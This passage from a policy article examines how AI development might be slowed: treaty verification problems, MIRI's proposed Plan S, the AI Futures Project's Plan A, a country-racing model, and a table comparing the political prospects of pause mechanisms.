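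### Agreements between countries

Inspectors can't do this work in another country without its consent. The New Indian Express compares the problem to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei's model for an international limit on the speed of AI development is the later limits on missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering users' questions.

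Fithian replies that inspectors need to detect only violations large enough to produce a model beyond Astra. This works well for large training runs but much less well for research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers checks on how declared chips are used, but these cannot cover a secret data centre where researchers develop better algorithms. Another option is for software to search all AI models' inputs and outputs for forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so this would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every cluster. Companies and armies would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors' software read their work.

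The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, known as Plan S, would involve much of this intrusion. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Countries would register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The halt would last until development could proceed safely. Such low limits leave a wide margin in case better algorithms reduce the computing power needed, but they would also affect many university laboratories and small companies that are far from the frontier.

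The AI Futures Project's Plan A would use international coordination to control when more capable models arrive, as part of a broader set of policies. In its published scenario, countries coordinate before they adopt serious rules at home, but the group has since written that starting with national rules may be better in reality. Lifland wants an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, and try to slow China by other means.

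Both plans depend on each government fearing the technology more than it fears missing out on it. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leading country pauses while the one behind sprints to catch up. In that model, the country behind stops sprinting once it expects more damage from a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply does not make it stop. If the model is right, sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack may do more for an agreement than export controls do. The September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

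### Which mechanisms politicians might accept

Anton Leicht, in *Threading the Needle*, calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". In a reply that appears to be his, under *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, he also expects politicians to leave limits on labs' internal use of models out of a pause. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he is more open to a coordinated slowdown. He also warns that even modest unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics, especially if agents replace junior office workers.

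The last column of the table extends his reasoning to the other mechanisms. His own published judgments concern pauses and a coordinated slowdown.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Who checks | Likely delay | Political prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A model reaches a stated ability | Licensed testers and a regulator | From days to decades | Good, since they resemble ordinary product regulation |
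| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | A lab finishes training a much more capable model | Embedded evaluators | About two months before AI research is fully automated | Fairly good, if every major lab has to wait |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | A starting date in law | Independent auditors | About a year | Weak, because it costs labs a lot and few voters would understand it |
| National halt to data centres | A new law | Building inspectors | Unknown, because existing sites continue | Strongest on the left and right wings |
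| Inference-only chips | An agreement between the United States and China | Governments, through chip registers | Ten years or more | Poor without a severe shock |
| Plan S | A treaty | International inspectors | Until superintelligence can be made safely | Very poor at present |

Leicht's analysis suggests that politicians may choose a measure voters can see over one that slows the most dangerous work. A local protest movement can win a halt to data centres, but hardly anyone will march for an audit of chip logs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends adjustable controls aimed at the part of AI development that causes the danger, which is almost the opposite of such a halt.

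A crisis could change these prospects quickly, and Holliday thinks more attacks on essential services might have that effect. Politicians would then use whatever tools were ready, so the Institute for Progress, writing in Noahpinion, favours preparing the option to pace development by taking steps that would be worthwhile anyway. Audited compute disclosures are a good example because they slow nobody down, and Dean and Larsen argue that they would make nearly every other approach work better.
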